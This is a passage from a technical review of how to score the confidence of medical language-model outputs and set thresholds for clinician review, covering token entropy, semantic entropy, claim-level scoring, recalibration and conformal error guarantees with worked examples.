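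Token scores seem to work better when each one covers a smaller piece of text. In *ReXTrust*, Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024) split the MedVersa model's reports into individual findings. For example, they treated "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" as three separate findings. On 424 imaging studies from 58 patients, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.736 for detecting findings that the radiologist's report did not fully support. A method that compared repeated reports reached 0.800, and a classifier trained on MedVersa's internal states reached 0.875.

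An AUROC of 0.736 is respectable for a score that needs no training and no extra reports. But GPT-4o, not a clinician, labelled the findings as supported or unsupported, using only the radiologist's report. A true finding that the radiologist had left out would therefore count as an error.

### Errors that experts marked in discharge summaries

The most direct test would compare the probabilities a model gave to its own words with errors that clinicians had marked in the text. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) reports a similar but less direct test on 200 discharge summaries for patients, half written by doctors and half by a language model. Two trained medical experts had marked every passage that the hospital record did not support. The researchers fed the summaries to six other models and measured each model's uncertainty at every token.

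On the two biomedical models for which the paper gives full results, token entropy distinguished unsupported words from supported ones only about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.54. Averaging entropy over neighboring tokens raised the AUROC only to between 0.51 and 0.69.

These results do not apply directly to S, because the models were reading text that others had written and because entropy depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one in the text. A model that writes its own summary might be more uncertain where it invents something.

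A statement marked "unsupported" can still be true. The experts marked 7.3% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries as unsupported, compared with 2.1% in the model's. In one example, a doctor told a patient to keep taking two heart drugs that the record did not mention, but the doctor may well have known about them from another source.

Xiao and colleagues got much better results by running each summary through the model twice, with and without the hospital record. Adding the record should make a word easier to predict if the record supports it, so a word that is just as easy to predict without the record may come from general medical knowledge or the style of such summaries. A classifier trained on the difference between the two runs and hundreds of other measurements had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94 on the same two models. The change in the model's output after adding the record was the most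 consistently useful measurement.

Even so, the classifier would raise many false alarms, because so few tokens are unsupported. In a 300-token summary with six unsupported tokens, a detector that caught five of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would flag 34 tokens, 29 of them wrongly. The area under the precision-recall curve accounts for this, because it rises when a larger share of the flagged tokens are unsupported. On the model-written summaries, the classifier scored between 0.19 and 0.31, depending on the model it used, while random flagging would score about 0.02.

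The sample was also small. The 100 model-written summaries contained only about 114 marked passages, and the researchers had to use some of them for training. They know of no other public collections of clinical summaries in which experts have marked each unsupported passage. Marking is slow and expensive because a trained clinician has to check every statement against the record.

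## Ways to improve the signal

A generation-confidence score can be too high, and it can also rank wrong outputs above correct ones. Recalibrating the score against known answers corrects its values, but improving the ranking requires information that the score does not contain, such as which tokens carry the meaning or what the model writes when it is run on the same case again.

### Recalibration

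Recalibration uses a calibration set, a group of cases with known correct answers, to learn a map from scores to observed accuracy. Three kinds of map are common. Temperature scaling divides the score's logit (which Shrestha and Kim used to spread out high scores) by a constant and converts the result back to a probability. Logistic fitting multiplies the logit by one constant and adds another before converting it back. Isotonic fitting finds the step function that best fits the outcomes while never decreasing as the score rises, without assuming a formula for its shape.

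The table applies all three to four invented outputs. The temperature is 3, and the logistic map subtracts 3.3 from the logit.

| Score | Correct? | Temperature scaling | Logistic map | Isotonic fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 0.97 | no | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | no | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The original scores average 0.95, although only half the outputs are correct. The logistic map lowers the average to 0.50 but keeps the scores in the same order. The correct output still scores higher in three of the four pairs of a correct and an incorrect output, so the AUROC stays at 0.75. Any strictly increasing map leaves the AUROC unchanged, including the eighth power applied to the ten diagnoses earlier.

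Isotonic fitting appears to be an exception, since it raises the AUROC to 0.88. It gives the misordered pair the same value, and a tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. But this gain came from fitting the map to the same answers used to measure it. On new cases, the outputs it ties could just as well have been in the right order, and tying them would lower the AUROC.

Temperature scaling is the simplest of the three but can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it. If outputs scored 0.90 were right only 30% of the time, a hospital would need one of the other two.

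A hospital could also fit a separate map from token probability to accuracy for each specialty. This can change the overall ranking of outputs, because the score then depends on the specialty as well as the token probability. If outputs scored 0.95 are right 90% of the time in cardiology and 60% of the time in dermatology, their new scores would be 0.90 and 0.60.

### Weighting tokens by meaning

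S gives every token the same weight, so a harmless choice of wording counts as much as the name of a disease. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, proposed a weighted version, TokenSAR. Software deletes each token in turn, and a separate language model measures how much the meaning of the text changes. The larger the change, the larger the token's weight *w*ᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the result is a measure of uncertainty:

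TokenSAR = −Σ *w*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

If every weight is 1/*k*, TokenSAR equals −log S, so exp(−TokenSAR) is on the same scale as S. Suppose a model writes "consistent with pulmonary embolism" for two patients, and each word is one token.

| | consistent | with | pulmonary | embolism | S | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | | |
| Patient 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
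| Patient 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

S is the same for both patients, but the weighted score is lower for the second, where the model was unsure about the diagnosis itself.

The measured gains are smaller than this example suggests. Duan and colleagues tested four open chat models on trivia and science questions, with five sampled answers per question. TokenSAR's AUROC averaged 0.678, compared with 0.644 for the length-normalized score. But the unweighted sum of log-probabilities, not divided by length, reached 0.675. Their medical results, on exam questions, are for a fuller method that also compares the sampled answers with one another. Its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.56 to 0.65 for the length-normalized score.

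The weights depend on how well a model measures meaning. *MARS* reports that TokenSAR can miss the words that answer the question and give all tokens nearly equal weights, which makes its score nearly the same as S. A general-purpose similarity model might also treat two sentences as nearly identical when they differ only in a dose or the word "no".

### Scoring each claim separately

Claim-conditioned probability scores one claim at a time and adjusts the token probabilities. When a model writes "The tumor is malignant", it might instead have written "cancerous", which means the same, or "large", which begins a different claim. Both alternatives lower the probability of "malignant", but only an alternative that contradicts it, such as "benign", is a reason to doubt the claim.

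The method comes from Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, and has four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into single claims, and software matches each claim to the words that express it.
2. For each word, the software looks up the most probable alternatives, usually ten, and substitutes them one by one.
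3. A small model labels each new version as implying the original, contradicting it or doing neither.
4. The software divides the probability of the words that keep the meaning by the probability of those that keep or contradict it. The claim's score is the product of these values over its words, with words such as "the" counting as 1.

Here are two invented patients for whom "malignant" had the same probability.

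| Possible word | Relation to "malignant" | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| malignant | original word | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| cancerous | same meaning | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| benign | contradiction | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| large | different claim | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| **Claim-conditioned probability** | | **0.94** | **0.54** |

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies of famous people, not on medical text. On 100 claims checked by human annotators, it had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.65 for the perplexity of the same claims. With automatic labels and four models, its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 for perplexity. Splitting a text into claims and applying S to each may therefore not be enough. All the methods also got worse as the biographies got longer, so they may work poorly on long discharge summaries.

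The calculation added only 3% to 8% to the running time, but that excludes splitting the text into claims. *IUQ* (2026) counts the tokens used at each stage of several such methods and reports an average of 262 for writing an answer and 2,906 for extracting its claims. A smaller model could do the splitting with less computation. The method would give a clinician a particular claim to check instead of a whole page, but it can't flag a fact that the summary leaves out.

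### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Flores and colleagues tried to account for multiple wordings by comparing the probabilities of up to 100 candidate texts. If the best few are far more probable than the rest, their scores treat the model as confident, even when no single text has a high probability. The scores worked better for translation and question answering than for summaries. But three probable texts might be three names for a heart attack or three different diseases, and the probabilities alone can't distinguish these cases.

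Semantic entropy can, because it compares what the texts mean. The software runs the same case several times, groups answers that imply each other, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

H = −Σ P(*c*) log P(*c*)

P(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. Some versions also weight each answer by its probability. If every answer means the same thing, H is 0.

In the appendicitis case from *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, ten of 15 answers agreed, three were acute gastroenteritis and two were viral gastroenteritis. With three groups, the entropy H is 0.86. If the software treats both kinds of gastroenteritis as one disease, H drops to 0.64. The grouping rule therefore has to suit the clinical decision. If the hospital only needs to know whether to call a surgeon, two groups are enough.

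In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Either answer could have a high S, since the two differ by one letter, but repeated runs reveal the disagreement. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, one of them from the life sciences, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which is calculated from length-normalized probabilities without grouping answers by meaning. A version that only counts answers did about as well as the one that uses probabilities, so the method also works with closed models.

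*Calibrated?* (2026) calls semantic entropy the most consistently calibrated method for clinical questions. However, the method groups answers by whether they imply one another, and this grouping becomes unreliable for longer answers. When Duan and colleagues checked answers averaging more than 20 tokens, they judged that about 37% of the decisions about whether one answer implied another were wrong or unhelpful.

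The other weakness is that a model can repeat the same error. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a question that a model answered wrongly five times with the same meaning, so the entropy of its answers was 0. Running the same model more times would not help. *CoE* (2026) instead compares several models, because models that are each consistent can still give different answers from one another.

The method also needs care when applied to lists of possible diagnoses. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) pools and groups the diagnoses from all runs, calculates the entropy over the groups and flags cases above a threshold. It describes an entropy of 0 as complete agreement, but if every run produced the same list of three diagnoses, each would make up a third of the pool and the entropy would be the maximum for three groups. Comparing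 whole lists, or only the top diagnosis in each, would avoid this.

### Training for confidence

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognize wrong answers. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, trained a simple one that takes 15 measurements of a single answer as input. These include averages and variations of the token probabilities, and estimates of how typical each token would be for a larger model. The table gives the classifier's balanced accuracy on medical questions, which is the average of the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that it identified correctly. Guessing gives 0.50.

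| Model | Geometric mean alone | 15 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The gains are considerable, and the model only has to run once per case. But the method needs access to the model's internal states, and the gains were measured using another language model to grade the answers.

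Developers can also train the model itself. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains language models to state the probability that their own answer is wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, October 2026) replaces written answers with probabilities. Its model receives a medical image, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. As in pretraining, the training penalty is based on the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

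The comparison model is the same base model, trained on the same images to write its answers. Its confidence score comes from the token probabilities of each possible answer. The table includes resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between high-scoring and low-scoring outputs, and higher values are better.

| Task | Calibration error, written answers | Calibration error, OmniMed-Jev | Resolution, written answers | Resolution, OmniMed-Jev |
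|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue and organ types | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.078 | 0.010 |
| Blood cell counts | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.000 | 0.109 |

Calibration improved greatly on all three tasks, but resolution rose only for cell counts. That gain was over a very weak baseline, since the comparison model's calculated probabilities did not favor the correct count in any of the 126 cases. Resolution fell for X-ray findings, but the drop is hard to interpret because resolution also depends on overall accuracy. A model that is right 97% of the time can't have a resolution above 0.03, however well it ranks its answers.

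OmniMed-Jev's clear benefit was better calibration. Recalibrating the written answers might have provided some of that with less effort, but the main comparison did not include a recalibrated version. OmniMed-Jev also needs a list of possible answers, so it can't score a free-text report.

### Models without exposed probabilities

For models that return only text, *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) estimated confidence from the path of the written reasoning. The model received a multiple-choice question without its answer options and reasoned through it four times. Software cut each chain of reasoning into overlapping 30-word passages and converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then measured how close the second-to-last passage was to each answer option. The closest option became the answer,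 and the gap between it and the others determined the confidence.

| Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 0.71 | 0.75 |

These AUROCs are for the option the software picked, which may differ from the answer the model would have given. In a smaller test with Gemini on MedQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.59.

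The method avoids the last passage because it often just restates the answer. On the science questions, closeness to an option in that passage was evidence against that option. Welch and colleagues' masking experiment points to the same problem. The method still needs answer options and some questions with known answers. For open questions, other models had to propose the options.

Hospitals can more easily ask the model to state its confidence, repeat the question, or do both. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* compared these methods on 94 multiple-choice cases, with 20 runs each. The combined score multiplies an answer's share of the runs by its average stated confidence. An answer given in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80% scores 48%.

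| Model | AUROC, stated confidence (first run) | AUROC, share of runs | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

For Claude, asking once worked at least as well as running the case 20 times. The researchers devised the combined score after collecting the data. With only 94 cases, most of these differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's combined score runs from 0.73 to 0.92.

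### Sampling only the doubtful cases

Sampling takes more computation than S because the model has to generate several answers. In the ultrasound study, GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens for one answer, and 29 minutes and 128,000 tokens for 20. Running the answers in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of tokens. The researchers concluded that about ten runs were enough. Semantic entropy also requires grouping the answers, which raised the time for five answers from 5.3 to 6.8 seconds in Duan and colleagues' tests. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes avoiding sampling by training a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal states.

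A hospital could also use S to decide which cases to resample. Suppose it accepts outputs that score at least 0.98, defers those below 0.80, and reruns the model ten times on each of the rest. It accepts one of these only if at least nine of the ten new answers match the original. The results for 1,000 invented outputs might look like this.

| Token score | Outputs | Wrong | Accepted | Accepted and wrong |
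|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or higher | 500 | 15 | 500 | 15 |
| 0.80 to 0.98 | 300 | 60 | 180 | 9 |
| Below 0.80 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The system accepts 680 outputs, of which 24 are wrong, so 96.5% of accepted outputs are correct. If it had accepted every output above 0.80 without sampling, it would have accepted 800, of which 75 would have been wrong. The two-stage rule needs 4,000 model runs, compared with 11,000 for sampling every case.

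But 15 of the 24 remaining errors had high token scores, so the system never sampled them and no second stage could catch them. The problem would be worse for a model like GPT-4o on exam questions, where most answers had probabilities close to 1. The rule also defers some correct answers that score low only because the model split its probability among several wordings. Sampling could have identified these. Ten more runs may well cost less than a few minutes of a clinician's time, so a hospital might do better to sample the low-scoring answers too, or every answer.

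No published study appears to have tested a rule in medicine that uses token scores to trigger repeated sampling. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) tested a related rule on general multiple-choice questions. If the probabilities were too spread out across the options, or the top option's probability was too low, the model was told to reason more carefully and try once more. *Cautious Next Token Prediction* (2025) works within a single answer, trying several continuations only where the next token is uncertain.

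The most closely related medical work is *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), which combines language models with human decision-makers and includes medical entrance exam questions. In one of its confidence checks, a model judges whether an answer is correct, and the token probability of "yes" is used as the confidence score. This adds a second judgment of the answer but does not test whether repeated answers agree.

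## Setting the threshold for review

A hospital can choose a threshold based on how well the threshold separates right outputs from wrong ones, how many outputs clinicians have time to read, what error rate the hospital will tolerate among accepted outputs, or what errors and reviews cost. The table applies all four rules to the ten invented diagnoses from the background section, six of which were correct.

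| Rule | Threshold | Accepted | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best separation (Youden index) | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| Clinician has time for three reviews | 0.92 | 7 | 2 |
| At most 10% of accepted outputs wrong | 0.97 | 3 | 0 |
| Lowest total cost, if a review costs 1, an uncaught error costs 50 and reviewers catch 80% of errors | 0.97 | 3 | 0 |

### Separation and reviewing capacity

The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When the aim is to find errors, sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the system defers, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. At a threshold of 0.94, the system defers three of the four wrong diagnoses and accepts five of the six correct ones, so the index is 0.75 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.58, the highest of any threshold. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* notes that researchers often define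 the optimal threshold as the one that maximizes this index. When a study reports the cut-off that "best separates" right from wrong answers, as with the exam questions, it has usually weighted sensitivity and specificity equally.

The equal weights in Youden's J imply that one kind of error is a certain number of times as bad as the other. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this ratio depends on how common the condition is. If a share *P* of outputs is wrong, accepting a wrong output counts as (1 − *P*)/*P* times as bad as deferring a correct one. The ratio is about 8 for a model that is wrong 11% of the time and 1 for a model that is wrong half the time. The same wrong dose would therefore count for less if it came from a worse model, which makes no clinical sense. Smits makes the same point about lung cancer, where an oncologist would hardly judge a missed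 case differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

A weighted version of the index avoids this by maximizing sensitivity + *R* × specificity, where

*R* = (cost of reviewing a correct output / net benefit of reviewing a wrong one) × (1 − *P*)/*P*

With the costs in the table, reviewing a wrong output saves 0.8 × 50 − 1 = 39 on average, and reviewing a correct one wastes 1. If 11% of outputs are wrong, *R* is 0.21, so sensitivity counts nearly five times as much as specificity. This method needs cases with known answers but not calibrated scores. Statistics can't determine the costs, and *From blue November to broader diagnosis* calls the choice of which error matters more a clinical decision.

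Setting the threshold by capacity is much simpler. If a model writes 200 outputs a day and clinicians have time for 60, the system sends them the 60 with the lowest scores. This requires only a score that ranks outputs reasonably well, without known answers or calibration. Oni and colleagues' simulation worked this way, with a fixed number of reviews per round. However, this method doesn't limit the errors that remain after review. If the model's error rate doubles, the clinicians still read 60 outputs, and many of the additional errors go into use unreviewed. If a hospital needs more reviews than its clinicians can do, it can leave the remaining outputs unused.

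### The costs of errors and reviews

The cost rule compares accepting an output with deferring it. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that the output is correct, and let *r* be the chance that the reviewer catches an error if there is one. Accepting the output has an expected cost of

(1 − *p*) × C_error

Deferring it costs one review, plus the cost of any error that the reviewer misses:

C_review + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) × C_error

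Accepting is cheaper when the first expression is smaller than the second. Subtracting (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) × C_error from both leaves (1 − *p*) × *r* × C_error < C_review, so the system should accept when

*p* > 1 − C_review / (*r* × C_error)

With costs of 1 and 50 and *r* = 0.8, the threshold is 1 − 1/40 = 0.975. The table gives the threshold for other values, with the cost of a review fixed at 1.

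| Cost of an error | Reviewer catches all errors | Catches 80% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.9975 | 0.995 |

Unlike a single threshold, the rule can treat a wrong drug dose and a wrong appointment date differently. If the dose error carries a loss of 500, the date error carries a loss of 5, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the rule sends a dose with a 0.97 chance of being correct for review but not a date with the same chance.

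The threshold is lower when reviewers are less careful, because each review prevents less harm. If *r* were only 0.02 in the middle row, the threshold would be zero and the system would accept every output. That would be the better of the two options, but a sensible hospital would look for a third, such as improving review or not using the model.

The rule also assumes that reviewers never turn a correct output into a wrong one. If they did so for 1% of the correct outputs they reviewed, the threshold in the main example would fall from 0.975 to 0.963. More importantly, *p* has to be a calibrated probability, because a threshold of 0.975 applied to an uncorrected S would not reflect the costs.

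### A target error rate

*Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) traces research on classifiers that may decline to answer back to the 1970s. It reports that El-Yaniv and Wiener moved away from explicit penalties because the penalty for declining is often hard to quantify. They instead studied the trade-off between coverage and the error rate among accepted outputs, an approach called selective classification or selective prediction. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied it to image classifiers with an algorithm that takes a desired error rate and finds a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted outputs below it.

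A target error rate is easier to explain to a hospital board than a cost ratio, but it applies to the average accepted output, so reliable outputs can hide a group that is well worth checking. Suppose 900 outputs each have a 0.99 chance of being correct and another 100 each have a 0.90 chance. If the system accepts all 1,000, it should expect 19 errors, or 1.9%, which meets a target of 2.5%. The cost rule would send the 100 doubtful outputs for review. Accepting them leads to ten expected errors at a cost of 500, while reviewing them costs 100 and leaves about two errors, which cost another 100, for a total of 200.

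The error rate among accepted outputs also doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls. Among the ten diagnoses, it is 0% when the system accepts three, 25% for four, 20% for five, 17% for six and 29% for seven. These rises and falls make it harder to prove a guarantee on the error rate.

### Thresholds for extracted facts

Shrestha and Kim use conformal prediction to set thresholds on S for facts extracted from medical documents. Conformal methods use a calibration set to turn almost any score into a decision rule with a statistical guarantee. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, but the calibration cases and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Cases sampled at random from one stable stream are exchangeable.

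GPT-4.1 extracted 110,664 scored entities, such as indications and adverse reactions, from 1,000 US drug labels. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick extracted body parts and findings from 100 chest X-ray reports. The software converted each entity's score S to log-odds, used the calibration set to choose a threshold for each category, and sent entities below the threshold to a reviewer.

The paper's two versions set that threshold differently. The first version's rule was meant to keep at least 90% of the *correct* entities. Suppose the calibration set has 99 correct entities, ranked from highest to lowest confidence score. The threshold is the score of the 90th. A new correct entity is equally likely to fall into any of 100 positions in this ranking, and 90 of those are above the threshold, so it has a 90% chance of being kept.

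That guarantee holds, but it does not limit errors. GPT-4.1's "uncertain" findings, where the radiologist had hedged, were correct only 30.5% of the time, and the first version deferred just 13.4% of them. Even if every deferred entity had been wrong, about 65% of the accepted ones would have been wrong too. The revised version of March 2026 therefore set a target for the error rate among accepted entities instead. (The book chapter that Shrestha and Kim published in July 2026 still reports the first version's deferral rates of 9% to 13%, so a reader who finds only the chapter will get a much rosier picture.)

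The table shows the revised results for the X-ray reports, with a target of at most 10% errors among accepted entities.

| Category | GPT-4.1, correct before review | GPT-4.1, deferred | Llama 4, correct before review | Llama 4, deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body part | 83.4% | 57.3% | 86.5% | 41.4% |
| Finding present | 82.7% | 52.1% | 90.5% | 0.2% |
| Finding absent | 83.3% | 62.6% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
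| Finding uncertain | 30.5% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| All categories | | 59.3% | | 19.6% |

No threshold met the target for uncertain findings, so the system deferred the whole category for both models. Neither model could meet a target of 5% at all.

Shrestha and Kim attribute the gap between the two models to how well each model's scores separate correct entities from incorrect ones, since the models' overall extraction quality was similar. But they measured quality with F1, which combines the share of extracted entities that are correct with the share of real entities that the model finds. Only the first share matters for the target. In two categories, just over 90% of the entities Llama 4 extracted were already correct, so almost none needed to be deferred. That explains much of the gap even if both models' scores separate correct from incorrect entities equally well.

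GPT-4.1's scores also helped little. The model was wrong on 16.7% of absent findings, and the system had to defer 62.6% of those findings to reach the target. If exactly 10% of the accepted findings were wrong, about 21% of the deferred ones would be too, so a reviewer would check roughly five deferred findings to find each error.

None of these thresholds can catch a finding that the model failed to extract, so a hospital could meet its target and still have incomplete records. GPT-4.1 missed 23% of the findings that were definitely present, and Llama 4 missed 28%.

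### Thresholds for each category

On the drug labels, GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident, with scores lower than its accuracy. On the X-ray reports, both models were overconfident. Shrestha and Kim suggest that standardized labels make entities easy to identify, while radiologists write in shorthand that often implies doubt. A model might confidently mark a finding as present when the report says it "cannot be excluded". A threshold set on drug labels would therefore be far too lenient for X-ray reports. *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data* (Kim, Foty and colleagues, 2025) also reports overconfident models, in a study of 10,000 clinic visits.

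An average error rate can also hide differences within one type of document. Across all the drug labels, only 2.3% of entities were wrong, so a single threshold could accept every entity and still meet a 5% error target. But when the software set a separate threshold for each section of the labels, it had to defer 41% to 100% of the entities in three sections. The worst was pediatric use, where 74.3% of entities were correct. The overall error rate was low mainly because more than half of all entities came from the adverse reactions section, which was far more accurate.

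GPT-5-mini decided which drug-label entities were correct, so the error rates there depend on another model's judgment. Physicians had annotated the X-ray reports.

### A guarantee that missed its target

Shrestha and Kim say their revised rule provides a finite-sample guarantee, meaning one that holds for a limited number of cases and not only as the number approaches infinity. The results on X-ray reports do not support this. The target was 90% correct among accepted entities, but one model reached 87.6% and the other 87.0%, which is about a quarter more errors than the target allowed.

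A valid method can miss its target on one test set by chance, and 100 reports is a small sample. But this method leaves no margin for chance, because it treats the raw error rate in the calibration set as the true rate when comparing it with the target. Suppose the system accepts 200 independent calibration entities at some threshold, and 20 are wrong. The observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could easily be 12%, since a sample of 200 would then contain 20 or fewer errors about 23% of the time.

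Searching for the threshold makes this worse. The software tries many values and keeps a lenient one that meets the target, so it tends to pick a threshold where the calibration set contained few errors by chance.

Entities from the same report are also not independent. If a model misinterprets a radiologist's abbreviation, it may repeat the error several times in one report. A standard correction divides the number of entities by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of entities per report and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report. With 12 entities per report and a correlation of 0.2, 1,200 entities contain as much information as 375 independent ones.

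In the first version, Shrestha and Kim split individual entities rather than whole reports into calibration and test sets. Entities from one report could then end up in both sets, which tends to make test results look better than they would on new reports. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Conformal Prediction*, Singer, Pazdernik and Sengupta (2026) calibrate over the full sequence of labels in a text instead of treating each entity as a separate case. A hospital could also split its data by patient and count how many patients have at least one error.

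### What a valid guarantee requires

To guarantee a limit on the error rate among accepted outputs, a method needs independent or exchangeable cases, a margin for chance variation, and a correction for trying several thresholds. *Learn then Test* (2021) provides the margin and the correction.

The method tests each threshold in a list of candidates against the hypothesis that its true error rate is above the target. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors in the calibration set if the true rate were exactly at the target, so a small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe. The method then applies a correction that limits the chance of approving even one unsafe threshold, and the hospital can use the most lenient threshold that passes.

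For example, suppose the target is 10%, the required confidence is 95%, and the system accepts 200 calibration outputs.

| Rule | Most errors allowed in 200 |
|---|---|
| Raw error rate, no margin | 20 |
| One threshold, fixed in advance | 12 |
| Ten candidate thresholds, simplest correction | 9 |

With 12 errors, the p-value is 0.032, which is below 0.05. With ten candidate thresholds, the simplest correction divides 0.05 by ten, so the p-value must be below 0.005. This guarantee lowers coverage, because a threshold that allows so few errors is usually stricter. Other corrections reduce coverage less. For example, if the hospital tests thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, from strictest to most lenient, and stops at the first failure, it can use 0.05 for every test.

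Another method, conformal risk control, replaces this margin with a very small adjustment, but its usual form only works for a measure that never gets worse as the threshold gets stricter. The ten diagnoses showed that the accepted error rate can get worse. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyzes the rule of choosing the lowest threshold that meets the target. It derives a correction from the rule's stability, which is how much the result can change when the data change by one case. Researchers can estimate this stability by repeatedly resampling the calibration set.

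A hospital could also limit residual errors as a share of all outputs. This share cannot increase as the threshold rises. With 1,000 calibration outputs and a target of 2%, the usual adjustment requires (errors + 1)/1,001 to be at most 0.02, which allows up to 19 accepted errors. But if the system accepted only 100 of the 1,000 outputs, 19% of the accepted outputs could be wrong.

Conformal risk control limits the average error rate over many possible calibration sets, so a hospital with an unlucky set may exceed its target. *Learn then Test* limits the chance of that happening, which seems more useful for a hospital that will set its threshold once and use it for months.

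*Act or Defer* applies related ideas to models that predict outcomes from patient records. Its method, StratCP, selects patients for immediate action while limiting the expected share of wrong selections. For each deferred patient, it gives the clinician a set of possible outcomes designed to include the true one at a chosen rate, which is more useful than only telling the clinician that the model is unsure.

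### How many cases a hospital needs

Suppose a hospital has fixed its threshold and wants to show that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong. It checks *n* accepted outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be 0.05 or less, which requires

*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1

The hospital therefore needs 299 accepted outputs with no errors. Drug safety researchers approximate this calculation with the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, if no event occurs among *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*.

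Any error raises the number required.

| Error rate to rule out | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The 299 cases must all be accepted outputs, so with coverage of 50% the hospital would need to run about 600 cases. With separate thresholds for eight categories, it would need 299 accepted outputs in each, or 2,392 in total. Rare categories may never reach 299. The X-ray reports contained only 88 uncertain findings, too few to show an error rate below 1% for them even if the confidence score had been perfect.

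Even a system that meets the limit can fail a test of the minimum size. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 outputs. A hospital that expects occasional errors should plan a larger test and fix its size beforehand. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the 95% confidence no longer applies.

### Conformal methods without token probabilities

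Conformal methods work with any score, so a hospital need not use token probabilities. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies of conformal methods for language models, up to early 2026. On average, methods that used only the text, such as measuring agreement among repeated answers, came closer to their target rates and produced smaller sets of possible answers than methods that used token probabilities or other internal values. The reviewers had expected the opposite, because internal values give a more direct view of the model's confidence.

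Most of these methods return a set of answers that should contain the correct one, say, 90% of the time. Smaller sets are more useful, and a hospital could accept a case when its set contains a single answer. In *TECP*, Xu and Lu (2025) generated ten answers to each general-knowledge question and used token entropy as the score. With a 10% error target, the guarantee held, but the average set kept close to nine of the ten answers, so a clinician would learn almost nothing from it.

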